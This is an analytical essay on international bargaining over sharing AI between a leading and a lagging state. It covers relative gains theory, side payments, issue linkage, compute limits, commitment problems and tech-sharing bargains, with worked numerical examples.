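# Side payments and issue linkage to offset relative losses from sharing AI with a rival

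## What a state loses by sharing AI, and what could repay it

Cooperation can benefit two rival states and still favour one of them. Scholars of international relations call what a state gains from a deal its *absolute gains*, and what it gains compared with its rival its *relative gains*. The distinction matters most when what is shared adds to military and economic strength, as artificial intelligence (AI) does. A state that is ahead in AI (the leader) may want to share some of it with a state that is behind (the laggard), for instance because harm from an unsafe system in the laggard's hands would spread across borders. But the laggard usually has more to learn, so the leader benefits from the exchange while losing part of its lead. It then has to ask whether the laggard could make up for that loss with money, a concession or a restriction on itself.

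The United States and China held talks on AI in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. An alert system transfers little technology between countries, but more ambitious cooperation would transfer a good deal.

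Suppose an index of national power scores the leader at 100 and the laggard at 70. The leader shares a set of AI methods, and joint work on them raises its own score to 104. The laggard, starting from further back, rises to 82. Both have gained, but the gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to 22, so the leader's relative loss is 8 points. There is no agreed measure of real power, which is itself an obstacle to compensation.

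Leading states have sometimes shared technology without asking for anything in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this to a clear common interest in avoiding accidental escalation, and to the simplicity of the early devices, which the Americans could explain without giving away weapons secrets. AI offers fewer cases this clear. Even in safety research, the paper notes, a leading state may hold back for fear that its rival will gain ground on it, either by applying the results or through access to the people and resources in a joint project.

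### What a leader can share, and what it can take back

Some safety methods also make a model more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of safety research and judge two of them, verification methods and protocols, easier for rivals to work on together. Verification methods are technical procedures for certifying a claim about an AI system or its hardware, and protocols are written procedures, such as common standards for reporting incidents. A protocol mostly contains what both sides already know, and a verification method can be limited to a claim already under discussion, such as how much computing power a training run used. Shared infrastructure and joint testing of models are harder, because infrastructure serves many purposes and tests for, say, biological-weapons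 capabilities involve state secrets. A leader cannot take back a method once the rival has understood it, so it can protect itself only by choosing what to share.

*Hosted access* leaves the leader with more control, because the recipient uses a model that runs on the leader's computers and never holds the model itself. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that a host can monitor use, update the safety filters, revoke access or shut the system down. Justen, in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other states, adds that the leader could supply a model one to three generations old, supply a narrow model for healthcare instead of a general one, or slow the model down.

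A state that hands over a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, gives up control of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall released weights, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those on a closed model. That warning concerns public releases, but weights passed privately to one government would be just as hard to get back.

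Chips, over which the United States and China have bargained since 2025, fall somewhere in between. A leader that rents out computing power in its own data centres can end the rental. It cannot cut off access to chips it has already shipped, although Justen mentions possible hardware that would permit only certain uses, such as training runs below a set size. But a sale of goods may pass on less than it seems to. For *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices. It concluded that selling a product does not usually transfer current knowledge of how to design and make it. The board worried far more about exporting *know-how*, because its release is irreversible and gives the recipient a competence on which to build many later gains. It advised against even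 trying to control the use of know-how through promises about what it would be used for.

A single payment for AI know-how, made at the time of the transfer, therefore has to cover a loss that may keep growing for years. The board's relaxed view of product sales applies poorly to AI chips, because the recipient uses them to make other products, AI models. The chips are more like what the board called "keystone" equipment, the machine that completes a production line, than like a finished aircraft.

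The power to withdraw a benefit protects the leader, but a cautious recipient will give less in return for a benefit it could lose. Justen observes that a state needs more credibility when the benefits it offers are revocable. Clare, Manning and Dennis point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that some forms of sharing also make the recipient dependent, and that leading states may use this dependence to gain influence. If so, a leader that provides hosted access may lose less of its advantage than one would expect from the recipient's benefits.

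### Whether states care who gains more

Scholars have long disagreed about how much weight a government should give to a shrinking lead. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued against scholars who held that international institutions can help states cooperate even though no higher authority enforces their promises. For Grieco, the lack of such an authority forces each state to guard its position, because its security ultimately depends on its power relative to others. On this view, a state that believes its partners are gaining more will reject a deal, leave it or sharply limit its participation, even if that means giving up large absolute gains. Grieco also expressed this as a formula, in which a gap in the rival's favour lowers the value of a deal.

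Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the premises but disputed the baseline, arguing that a state has to compare a deal with what will happen if it refuses. A state may resent an ally's much larger gain from an alliance but still join because the alternative is destruction by a common enemy. Likewise, a state that stands to gain more than its partner will still refuse if it does better on its own.

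The number of rivals also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states. It gives good grounds for treating their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual refusal. The effect weakens with more than two competitors. The intuition is that a state may lose ground to its partner in a deal while both gain on everyone outside it. Bucknall and colleagues call the United States and China the two leading AI powers, and so far as the contest is between those two alone, it fits the setting where Snidal found the effect strongest. But Snidal also found that seeking relative gains does much less harm when the two states' absolute gains had not already put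 them in a prisoner's dilemma, which seems to describe the permissive action links.

Earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement over absolute and relative gains to different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it instead to the constraints that states face, above all whether one of them could later turn an advantage into the use of force. A state has reason to fear a partner that gains more when the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make force a real option, but when those losses are too high, it can take the larger absolute gain and ignore who gains more. Miller (2025), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, draws the lesson that the security environment produces concern for relative gains, and that scholars on both sides had mistaken this concern for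 a cause.

*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) sets out the remaining differences among the three. Grieco still held that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist case instead of meeting it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, leaves out other reasons why states care about relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on the disputed assumptions. For AI, Powell's approach is probably the most useful of the three, because it makes the size of the loss depend on what is shared. A rival gains little military capability from hosted access to a model that reads medical scans, but a good deal from help in finding flaws in other states' computer networks.

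### What the laggard can offer in return

A state's *no-deal outcome* is what it expects if negotiation fails, so it is the least the state will accept. The *bargaining range* is the set of terms that every party prefers to no deal. Without a deal, an AI leader's advantage could still shrink, because rivals do their own research and technology spreads. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models with public weights trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The leader's loss from sharing therefore excludes whatever the laggard would have gained anyway.

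A *side payment* is something of value, in money or in kind, that one party gives another in return for accepting a deal it would otherwise refuse. In *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay model it as a second dimension of the bargain, alongside the disputed policy, that the parties can readily convert into money. In one of their examples, the United States kept its cotton subsidies after the World Trade Organization ruled against them in 2008, and agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year.

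*Issue linkage* means settling separate issues together, so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, say that linkage and transfers are probably the most popular strategies scholars have proposed for bringing countries into agreements. Sebenius stressed in *Negotiation arithmetic* that negotiators can add and subtract issues, sometimes with decisive effect on the outcome. If the parties accept each part of an agreement only because it comes with the others, the agreement is a *package deal*.

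A laggard with money can pay the leader for sharing. It can also make a concession in the same field, such as handing over a technology in which the leader is behind, which is where the Defense Science Board recommended looking for exchanges. Or it can make a concession on an unrelated issue, such as a tariff or a border. Each of these adds to the leader's gain from sharing.

A *compute limit*, an agreed ceiling on the AI chips or computing work available to the recipient, instead reduces what the recipient gains. The restrictions on hosted access that Justen lists do the same, though the leader can impose those by itself. A *verification right*, the right to check by inspection or technical means that the other side keeps its promises, shifts little power by itself and mainly serves to make a limit believable. However, Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors in a data centre could also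 learn about the hardware installed there and its vulnerabilities. This gives the inspecting state an extra benefit and the other state a reason to refuse.

The earlier example shows how a payment and a limit differ, if one point of money buys one point of power.

| Terms | Leader | Laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Sharing, nothing in return | 104 | 82 | 22 |
| Sharing, and the laggard pays the leader 4 | 108 | 78 | 30 |
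| Sharing, and a compute limit costs the laggard 8 | 104 | 74 | 30 |

A payment of 4 points closes a shortfall of 8 because it lowers the laggard's gain by 4 and raises the leader's by 4. The limit has to take 8 points from the laggard to close the same shortfall, which reduces the two states' combined gain from 16 points to 8. But the limit acts directly on the capability that worries the leader, while a cash payment may come from funds that the laggard would never have spent on AI or arms, and so take nothing from its strength. If the limit takes more than 12 points from the laggard, the laggard is better off with no deal.

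### Two tests of compensation

A leader that asks to have its position preserved may mean either of two things. *Gap unchanged* means that the difference in power between the two states is the same after the deal as before, as in the last two rows of the table. *No worse off* means that the sharing state values the whole deal at least as highly as no deal. A leader that wins a concession on a border dispute may be content even though the concession adds nothing to its power and the gap stays at 22. The United States evidently thought itself no worse off for sharing permissive action links, even without payment.

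*Gap unchanged* is the stricter demand, and it leaves almost no room for bargaining when both sides make it. In the example, a leader that insists on a gap of at least 30 points needs a payment of at least 4, and a laggard that refuses to let the gap grow will pay at most 4, so they can agree only on exactly 4. If each state looked only at its own total, the laggard would pay up to 12, and the leader would share for nothing or even pay up to 4 to do so. Whether the gap stays the same also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. With a payment of 4, the difference stays at 30 points, but the leader's advantage over the laggard falls from 43 to 38 per cent.

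Sharing AI can also leave the leader worse off even if its lead does not shrink, because both states can become more dangerous as they advance. Bucknall and colleagues count a general advance in harmful capabilities as a separate risk from a rival's catching up, and Justen adds that shared technology may lead to misuse or contribute to dangerous development elsewhere.

Justen draws a related distinction between benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, and power-sharing, which shifts it. Justen argues that a state asked to abandon its own advanced AI programme may hold out for power. Under the strict test, the leader could then give the rival only as much power as the rival surrenders with its programme. Powell's argument suggests that the leader could relax this test if the rival could not turn the narrower gap into usable force. Because AI is such a general technology,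 the leader may have to decide before it knows whether the rival could do so.

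## When a payment can make a deal acceptable: bargaining theory

Grieco's formula offers a way to work out how large a payment has to be. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, a state values a deal at

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much the state cares about the difference. If k is 0, the state looks only at its own gain. As k rises, each unit of the rival's advantage takes more away from the value of the deal. The formula also works in the other direction, so a state that gains more than its rival counts the difference as an extra benefit. Grieco expected k to be lower between allies than between adversaries, but never zero.

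Lieshout noticed that the formula is milder than Grieco's claim that a state will stay out of a deal if its partner gains more. Suppose a state gains 25, its partner gains 60, and k is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect, but it is useful for studying compensation because it makes concern about the gap a matter of degree, which a large enough payment can outweigh. Measuring both gains relative to the no-deal outcome, so that refusing is worth zero, also meets Lieshout's objection about the baseline.

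### The range of acceptable payments

Suppose that sharing AI brings the leader a gain of 2 and the laggard a gain of 10, and that k is 1 for both. The leader's lead then shrinks by 8. Without a payment, the leader values the deal at 2 − 8 = −6 and refuses. It would share without a payment only if k were 0.25 or less. A payment of T from the laggard reduces the leader's relative loss by 2T, because the leader gains T and the laggard gives up T.

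| Payment T | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain | Shrinkage of the lead | Value to leader | Value to laggard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | −6 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 12 | 0 |

The leader is no worse off once T reaches 2, and the gap between the two is unchanged at T = 4. Above T = 6 the laggard refuses, even though it would still gain in absolute terms, because the gap would widen too much. The bargaining range therefore runs from 2 to 6.

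For other values of k, the range extends 6/(1 + 2k) on either side of 4, so its width is 12/(1 + 2k), where 12 is the two states' combined gain. When k is 0, the width is 12, and the leader would pay up to 2 to share. When k is 5, the width is about 1.1. In a pure contest for rank, where each state cares only about the difference between them, the range shrinks to the single point T = 4, at which neither state improves its rank and so neither has a reason to sign.

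The payment that keeps the gap unchanged always lies in the middle of the range. So if money moves freely and both states care at least a little about their own gains, Grieco's formula never rules out a deal that raises the combined gain. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, made the general point that a relative-gains problem blocks a deal only if the states cannot promise not to exploit their gains later and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. Fearon complained that believers in the problem had never explained when the second condition holds. Grieco had replied to an earlier version of this objection that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. That may well describe how states behave, but it does not explain what stops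 them from bargaining the problem away.

Fearon suggests, as one possible explanation, that states might prefer no deal to any possible division if they strongly dislike risk and cannot predict who will gain more. This fits AI fairly well, because the leading state can hardly know what a shared method will be worth to its rival in five years, and so cannot work out what payment would keep the gap between them unchanged.

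The two states may also quarrel over where in the range the payment should fall. Both prefer any payment between 2 and 6 to no deal, but the leader wants 6 and the laggard wants 2. Fearon argues that states bargain harder when they expect an agreement to last, because a slightly better share is worth more over decades than over months, and that each may hold out even when the delay does it great harm. Fearon partly explains the early Cold War arms race this way. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon's argument therefore predicts long delays in negotiating a permanent transfer of AI know-how. However, Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, points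 out that a small range can produce a quick agreement if both sides know where it lies, since there is little left to haggle over. The narrower range that rivalry creates therefore does not have to slow the talks.

### Money that leaves the gap open

The table assumes that money converts fully into power, so each unit the laggard pays weakens it by one unit and strengthens the leader by one. Suppose instead that each unit paid restores only half a unit of the leader's lead, rather than two, although both states still value the money itself in full. With k at 1, the leader now accepts any payment of at least T = 4, and the laggard refuses to pay more than T = 12. Preserving the full lead would take a payment of 16, so any deal both states accept leaves the leader no worse off but with a smaller lead.

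The laggard would pay 12 for a gain of 10 because Grieco's formula credits it with an extra benefit from catching up. A state that minded falling behind but took no satisfaction in gaining ground would pay no more than 10. That state would be closer to the people in *An Exploratory Foray into the Inclination to Cooperate* (Stark and Kosiorowski, 2026), who suffer stress from relative deprivation. Neither state would pay 16. Under Grieco's formula, the laggard would agree to keep the gap unchanged only if money had at least 40 per cent of its full effect on the gap.

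The effect of a payment depends on what the two states would do with the money. The laggard may have had cash to spare, and the leader may have little to buy with it, because a rich state that is short of engineers, electricity or a mineral that others control cannot always get more by spending more. In Lieshout's model of realism, each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before, which suggests that a wealthy leader will place little value on extra cash.

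A concession in kind can succeed here because it directly changes the gap in strength. If the laggard hands over a technique in which the leader is behind, or a scarce material that the leader's chip factories need, the leader gains strength without having to find a seller. In the example, a concession that costs the laggard 4 units of strength and gives the leader 4 would make the deal acceptable, which a payment of 16 could not.

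States have demanded payment for sharing military technology before. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, recounts the failure of a European fighter-aircraft project between 1983 and 1985. France and West Germany could both have saved money by building the aircraft together, and they had cooperated on defence before. West Germany, whose aircraft industry had grown strong, demanded an equal partnership. France would not agree without a substantial side payment. One of the main reasons was its fear that the Germans would "take the technology and run" and compete with French fighters in Third World markets. France's worry was mostly commercial because the two states were allies, but they still failed to agree on how to divide the work and the gains. A side payment between military rivals would have to cover much more than commercial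 losses.

### Trading one issue for another

In most of the well-known attempts at issue linkage, a state that dominates one area has used that power as leverage in others. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) gives a different reason for linkage, taken from the economic theory of exchange. States can link issues for the same reason that people trade goods, because both sides gain.

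The gain comes from differences in how states rank the issues. Suppose that when the leader shares an AI system, it loses 3 and the laggard gains 8, and that when the laggard opens its market to foreign firms, it loses 2 and the leader gains 7. The losing state would refuse either deal on its own. Together, the deals leave the leader with a net gain of 4 and the laggard with a net gain of 6, because each gives up something it ranks low for something it ranks high. Cash cannot do this, because the laggard would have to lose 7 to give the leader 7.

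However, a leader concerned about the gap may prefer cash. Sharing the system opens a gap of 11. If every gain and loss counted as power, the market concession would close 9 of that, while a cash payment of 7 would close 14, because the laggard loses the 7 that the leader gains. A concession that takes little from the laggard hardly weakens it. Linkage is therefore very good at leaving the leader no worse off but less good at preserving its lead, which concessions do best when they hurt the state making them.

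Linkage also helps with issues that do not divide well. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) studies disputes in which half of the prize is worth less than half of its full value. For example, an island is easier to defend whole, and a blend of two technical standards may work badly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the whole prize is worth 1 to either state, but an even split gives each only 0.25. With two such disputes, splitting both prizes evenly gives each state a total of 0.5, while taking one whole prize each gives both states 1.

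An added issue can also spoil a deal. Suppose the leader in the earlier example insists on settling a border dispute as well, and that a settlement in its favour would be worth 4 to the leader and leave the laggard 9 worse off. The laggard's gain of 6 turns into a loss of 3, so it rejects the whole package, including the parts both sides wanted. The two states can rescue the deal by leaving the border out of the talks, which Sebenius called subtracting an issue. Carraro and Marchiori note that the pioneers of linkage, Tollison and Willett and Sebenius, also emphasised how much it adds to the cost of negotiating, even when it works.

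The trouble in the border example comes from insisting on the link. In *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2002) distinguish linkage, the freedom to make agreements that cover several issues, from *tie-in*, a rule that forbids agreements on one issue alone. In their model, countries that trade with one another also pollute one another's territory, and each can sign separate agreements with different partners. A tie-in can support a global agreement when the environmental stakes are small relative to the gains from trade. When pollution controls are expensive and a country can gain little by free-riding on a partial environmental agreement, a tie-in can break up a global agreement that would otherwise hold, because it makes it attractive for a single country to stay out of everything.

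Urpelainen found that the option to link issues cannot make either party worse off in two-party talks, but can do so in talks among many parties unless each has a veto. Linkage would therefore be less risky in an AI bargain between two leading powers than in a treaty among dozens of states. But the two powers may want to trade away things that matter to allies who are not part of the talks.

### How payments change the amount shared

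The possibility of payment also affects how much a leader shares. Kennard and colleagues model one round of bargaining in which one state makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. When the model is applied to AI, the leader proposes an amount of sharing, x, and a payment, T. Sharing itself only harms the leader, whose loss, c(x), rises faster as x grows. The laggard's benefit, v(x), rises more slowly as x grows. Both states know what each would get without a deal.

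If the states cannot use payments, the leader shares just enough to make the laggard indifferent between the offer and no deal. A laggard with a better no-deal outcome therefore gets more technology. If they can, the leader shares up to the point where sharing a little more would hurt the leader as much as it would help the laggard. It then charges the laggard an amount equal to the laggard's entire gain over no deal.

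Suppose that v(x) = 12x − x² and c(x) = x², and that the leader's payoff without a deal is −10, perhaps because it fears an accident with the laggard's own unsafe systems. If the leader cannot take payment, it shares 1 unit when the laggard's payoff without a deal is 11, and 2 units when that payoff is 20. If payment is possible, the leader shares 3 units in both cases, and the laggard pays 16 in the first and 7 in the second. The amount shared also doesn't depend on who controls the offer. If the two states in the second case divide the combined gain equally, instead of the leader taking all of it, the payment falls from 7 to 3 and the leader still shares 3 units.

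Kennard and colleagues use this result to argue against the realist belief that powerful states shape the content of international agreements. They argue that when payments are possible, power affects only who pays whom and how much. For AI, this would mean that the two governments could decide how much to share on its merits, and their rivalry would affect only the payment.

This result assumes that states have as much money as they need, value every unit of it equally, and care only about their own totals, which may not hold between rivals. A leader that wants to preserve its lead also cares about the price because the laggard may turn whatever it keeps into strength. The result shows how a payment can make a deal efficient and leave the leader no worse off, but not that any payment will keep the gap unchanged.

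### Claims that the other side cannot check

Kennard and colleagues show that side payments can make agreement less likely when the leader does not know what the laggard would get without a deal. Scholars have usually assumed that such payments make agreement more likely. To illustrate with the same numbers, suppose that the laggard would get between 8 and 28 without a deal, with every value equally likely, and that only the laggard knows the value. Almost any such laggard could gain from some deal with the leader.

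If the leader can take payment, its best offer is 3 units of sharing for a payment of 9. That is worth 27 − 9 = 18 to the laggard, which accepts if its no-deal outcome is 18 or less, a 50 per cent chance. If payment is impossible, the leader's best offer is 2 units for nothing. That is worth 20 to the laggard, so the chance of agreement rises to 60 per cent. The leader still prefers to be able to take payment, because its average gain from the talks is then 5 rather than 3.6.

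Payments make an agreement more valuable to the leader, which is a reason to be generous, but they can also increase how much the leader gives up by being generous. At 2 units of sharing, the leader can raise the laggard's benefit by 1 unit by sharing slightly more, and it loses only about half a unit itself. If it lowers the price instead, it loses a full unit for every unit the laggard gains. In this example the second effect is stronger, so the leader asks for too much and more of the talks fail. With other numbers, payments would raise the chance of agreement, and Kennard and colleagues think the usual assumption is often right.

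The leader may also be unsure how much the laggard wants the technology. An eager laggard has a reason to seem lukewarm so that it gets a lower price. In the bargaining model, the leader responds by offering a choice between a lot of sharing at a high price and a little at a low price. To keep an eager laggard from choosing the small package, the leader includes less sharing in it than would be best for the two states together, and gives a discount on the large one. If the leader can do well enough without a deal, it offers only the large package, and the talks fail when the laggard really is lukewarm. So if a leader offers full access to its best model alongside cheap access to a weak one, it may have limited the weak model as much to protect the price of full access as for security.

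The leader also has reasons to mislead. If the leader in the first example gains 2 but reports a gain of 0, the payment that would appear to keep the gap unchanged rises from 4 to 5. The laggard cannot easily check this report, because the gain depends on the leader's own research and military plans.

Urpelainen modelled this incentive for states that may come to depend on cooperation. Two states choose between shallow cooperation, worth 1 in total, and deep cooperation, worth more but hard to reverse. Once they cooperate deeply, the state that could leave more easily can demand better terms. If deep cooperation is worth 2, one state may end up with 3 and the other with −1. If both know which of them is vulnerable, the stronger state pays the other 1 and they cooperate deeply.

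If states do not know whether the other side is strong or vulnerable, a strong state should claim to be vulnerable. The claim would earn it compensation from another strong state and save it from paying a vulnerable one. Talks in which states simply declare their position therefore cannot produce deep cooperation in which a strong state compensates a vulnerable one, even if a third party would enforce the deal and payments cost nothing to make. When unequal partners do cooperate, the vulnerable state sometimes ends up paying the strong one. Urpelainen sees a similar pattern in the 1988 free trade agreement between the United States and Canada, in which Canada worried more about becoming dependent and also made most of the concessions.

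Urpelainen describes two possible remedies, but neither is easy. A vulnerable state could prove that it is vulnerable by doing something a strong state would find too burdensome to imitate, but strong states generally find policy changes easier, so such actions may not exist. Alternatively, both states could hand the decisions to an international organisation, but this works only if the organisation can carry out the policy itself. In practice, Urpelainen says, states more often limit how deeply they cooperate than compensate the loser. For AI, that would mean sharing less, or sharing things that are easier to withdraw.

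A payment may also reveal what the state offering it is like. *Can money buy peace?* (Kim and Kim, 2025) describes a model in which offering money gives the other side a reason to act peacefully and also sends a credible signal about the payer. The signal is more likely to work when both players react to each other in the same way, for example by answering toughness with toughness. If one does so while the other gives way, the uncertainty may remain and the risk of a costly conflict rises. A leader and a laggard in AI could easily differ in this way, since one is defending a position and the other is trying to change it.

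### Paying the losers at home

A deal can compensate a state without compensating the people in it who lose. Suppose the laggard pays 4 to the leader's treasury, which brings the leader's total gain to 6, but the leader's AI companies lose 3 because they now face a better-equipped competitor. If the companies have enough support in the legislature, they can block a deal that benefits the country as a whole. Mayer's solution is an *internal side payment*, by which winners within a country compensate the losers, either directly or by conceding on another domestic issue. Here the government could pass 3 of the 4 on to the companies and keep 1.

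Mayer gives an example from the Tokyo Round of trade talks in the 1970s. The European Community wanted to make a concession on prunes to the Americans that would hurt French growers. A Community official visited the growers and arranged for changes in the Community's payment rules to give them as much as the concession would cost them. This compensation is fairly easy to calculate for prunes. It would be harder to calculate for an intelligence agency that believes sharing AI will weaken it, because the agency does not measure its losses in money.

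Divisions at home can also help a state negotiate abroad. A leader that would accept a payment of 2 can say that its legislature will reject anything below 5, and if the laggard believes this, the leader gets more. Mayer adds that a state will especially value this advantage if it cares more about relative gains than absolute ones. In experiments by Mayer and David Lax, the outside party could not see the divided side's internal negotiations. Mayer suspects that the divided side would have gained less from its divisions if those negotiations had been visible.

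An internal side payment removes domestic opposition to a deal, but also the bargaining advantage that opposition gives a government. A government that can easily compensate its companies will find it hard to persuade a rival that their opposition prevents it from conceding more. Each government may therefore prefer to wait for the other to compensate its own losers first. Mayer notes that under some assumptions this resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither government pays and both end up with a worse agreement or none.

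## Whether the promise would be kept: models of shifting power

Most of the models in the previous section assume that states carry out the deals they agree to. No court can hold a state to such a deal, so each side has to consider what the other will want to do later. A *commitment problem* arises when both states would gain from a promise but one of them will later have reason to break it.

Sharing AI is especially exposed to this problem because the laggard may be stronger a year later and can use that strength to demand more technology or to pay less for it. If the leader sold grain instead, the two states would still bargain from much the same positions.

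### Concessions that change later bargaining

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem with territory. In the model, two states divide a stretch of land anew in every period. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or goes to war, with odds of winning that depend on how much land each held in the previous period. Fearon found that the states avoid war, even though giving up land weakens a state in the next period, as long as they can divide the land finely and a small change in land makes only a small change in the odds. In each period, the proposer demands the most land that the other state would give up rather than fight.

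The long-run outcome depends on how much strength the land adds. If it adds little, the demands shrink and the two states settle on a stable division. If it adds a lot, the state that starts out weaker loses all or nearly all of its land, step by step. At every step that state is no worse off than if it had fought, yet the gap between the two keeps growing. A leader that shares AI in small steps, each acceptable when it is made, could lose its lead in the same way.

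In Fearon's model, war can break out when ceding territory would abruptly change the odds of military victory. If a river separates two states, a foothold on the far bank may bring a sudden military advantage. The state that holds the bank cannot safely trade it for a promise of no further demands, because the other state will have no reason to keep the promise once it is across. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) identifies the same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and bargaining over things that affect future power. In each case, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power. For AI, steadily releasing older methods resembles ceding land in small slices, while handing over the weights of a frontier model may be more like giving up the river bank.

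### How large a shift money can cover

Kennard and colleagues added a shift in power to their model of side payments. The states now bargain twice, and the second round represents the entire future. Between the rounds, one state's no-deal outcome improves by Δ. This rising state makes the payments, as a laggard would when buying AI, but it cannot pay more than a fixed budget. They find that payments can make up for a moderate shift but not for a very large one (Proposition 7).

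In the previous section's example, the leader shares 3 units and a laggard with a no-deal outcome of 11 pays 16. Suppose also that the laggard can pay at most 20 and that both states give the future four times the weight of the present (a discount factor of 0.8). Kennard and colleagues' formulas then give four ranges.

| Improvement in the laggard's no-deal outcome | Bargain in the first round |
|---|---|
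| Up to 11.25 | 3 units for the usual payment of 16 |
| 11.25 to 12.25 | 3 units for a payment that rises from 16 to 20 |
| 12.25 to 14.5 | Fewer than 3 units for the full 20 |
| Above 14.5 | No deal |

The leader asks for more in the first round because it expects to receive less in the second. For example, if the laggard's no-deal outcome improves by 12, the later payment falls from 16 to 4. Because the future has four times the weight of the present, the laggard must offer 4 units of money now for each further unit of improvement. Once the laggard's budget runs out, the leader makes up the rest by sharing less technology. If the improvement exceeds 14.5, the leader would reject even a payment of 20 in return for no technology. A payment made today can achieve less when the two states care more about the future.

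Proposition 7 is about a shift in power that will happen whatever the states agree, for instance because the laggard's economy is growing faster. When the shared AI itself causes the shift, the leader can limit it by sharing less. But the proposition only establishes the conditions under which the leader is no worse off, and a laggard could pay the full 20 and still close much of the gap.

### A laggard that pays by holding back

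A laggard can offer restraint as well as money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a *tech-sharing bargain*, in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up pursuing a more dangerous one. Its historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In the AI version, the dangerous technology is "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation of both states.

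Each state starts with a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader is some number of discoveries ahead. Every period then runs as follows.

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery takes a state beyond anything either knew before, there is a fixed chance that it brings transformative AI. Once that happens, neither state has any further moves.
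4. If one state is still ahead, it decides how many of its extra discoveries to share. The recipient runs no risk of accidents with these, because the leader has already tried them out.

If only one state has a discovery, that state receives a benefit in every later period. If both have it, they split the benefit equally. The first state to reach transformative AI gains a further amount in every later period, and the other state suffers a loss in each of those periods.

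Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the distance between them stays the same. The leader does not share after the final discovery, which brings transformative AI. If the leader fails to share when it should, or the laggard does research, cooperation ends for good, a punishment game theorists call a *grim trigger*. The states then race until one of them wins or, in some versions, until one falls so far behind that it drops out.

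The laggard compensates the leader by refraining from its own research. This guarantees that the leader will finish first and spares both states the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. In return, the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. While the bargain lasts, it passes the strict test of compensation because the gap in knowledge doesn't change. When the leader finishes, the gap in power widens sharply in its favour, as the laggard accepted in advance.

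### Why the gap must be neither too small nor too large

In the main worked case, the discount factor is 0.95 and research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time. One in ten discoveries at the frontier leads to transformative AI. A discovery is worth 0.9 a period, and each state's research causes accidents from which both states lose 0.25 a period on average. The winner of the race gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4.

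| Leader's head start | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Defects | Would cooperate | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Cooperates | Cooperates | Sharing |
| 3 or more | Would cooperate | Defects | Race |

A laggard that is only one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up. When the gap is three discoveries, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep what it has found to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

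With the same numbers, the leader is tempted to break its promise because it loses half of a discovery's benefit by sharing it. This loss is 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today. The leader can avoid it only once by refusing to share, because the laggard then starts its own research and learns at roughly the same rate as before. Refusing also exposes the leader to the laggard's accidents, its slightly faster learning and the chance that it wins. The leader keeps its promise only if it faces a real risk of defeat. When the laggard is too far behind to win, the accidents and faster learning reduce the leader's payoff by only about 6.4 in today's value, less than the 8.6 it saves by refusing.

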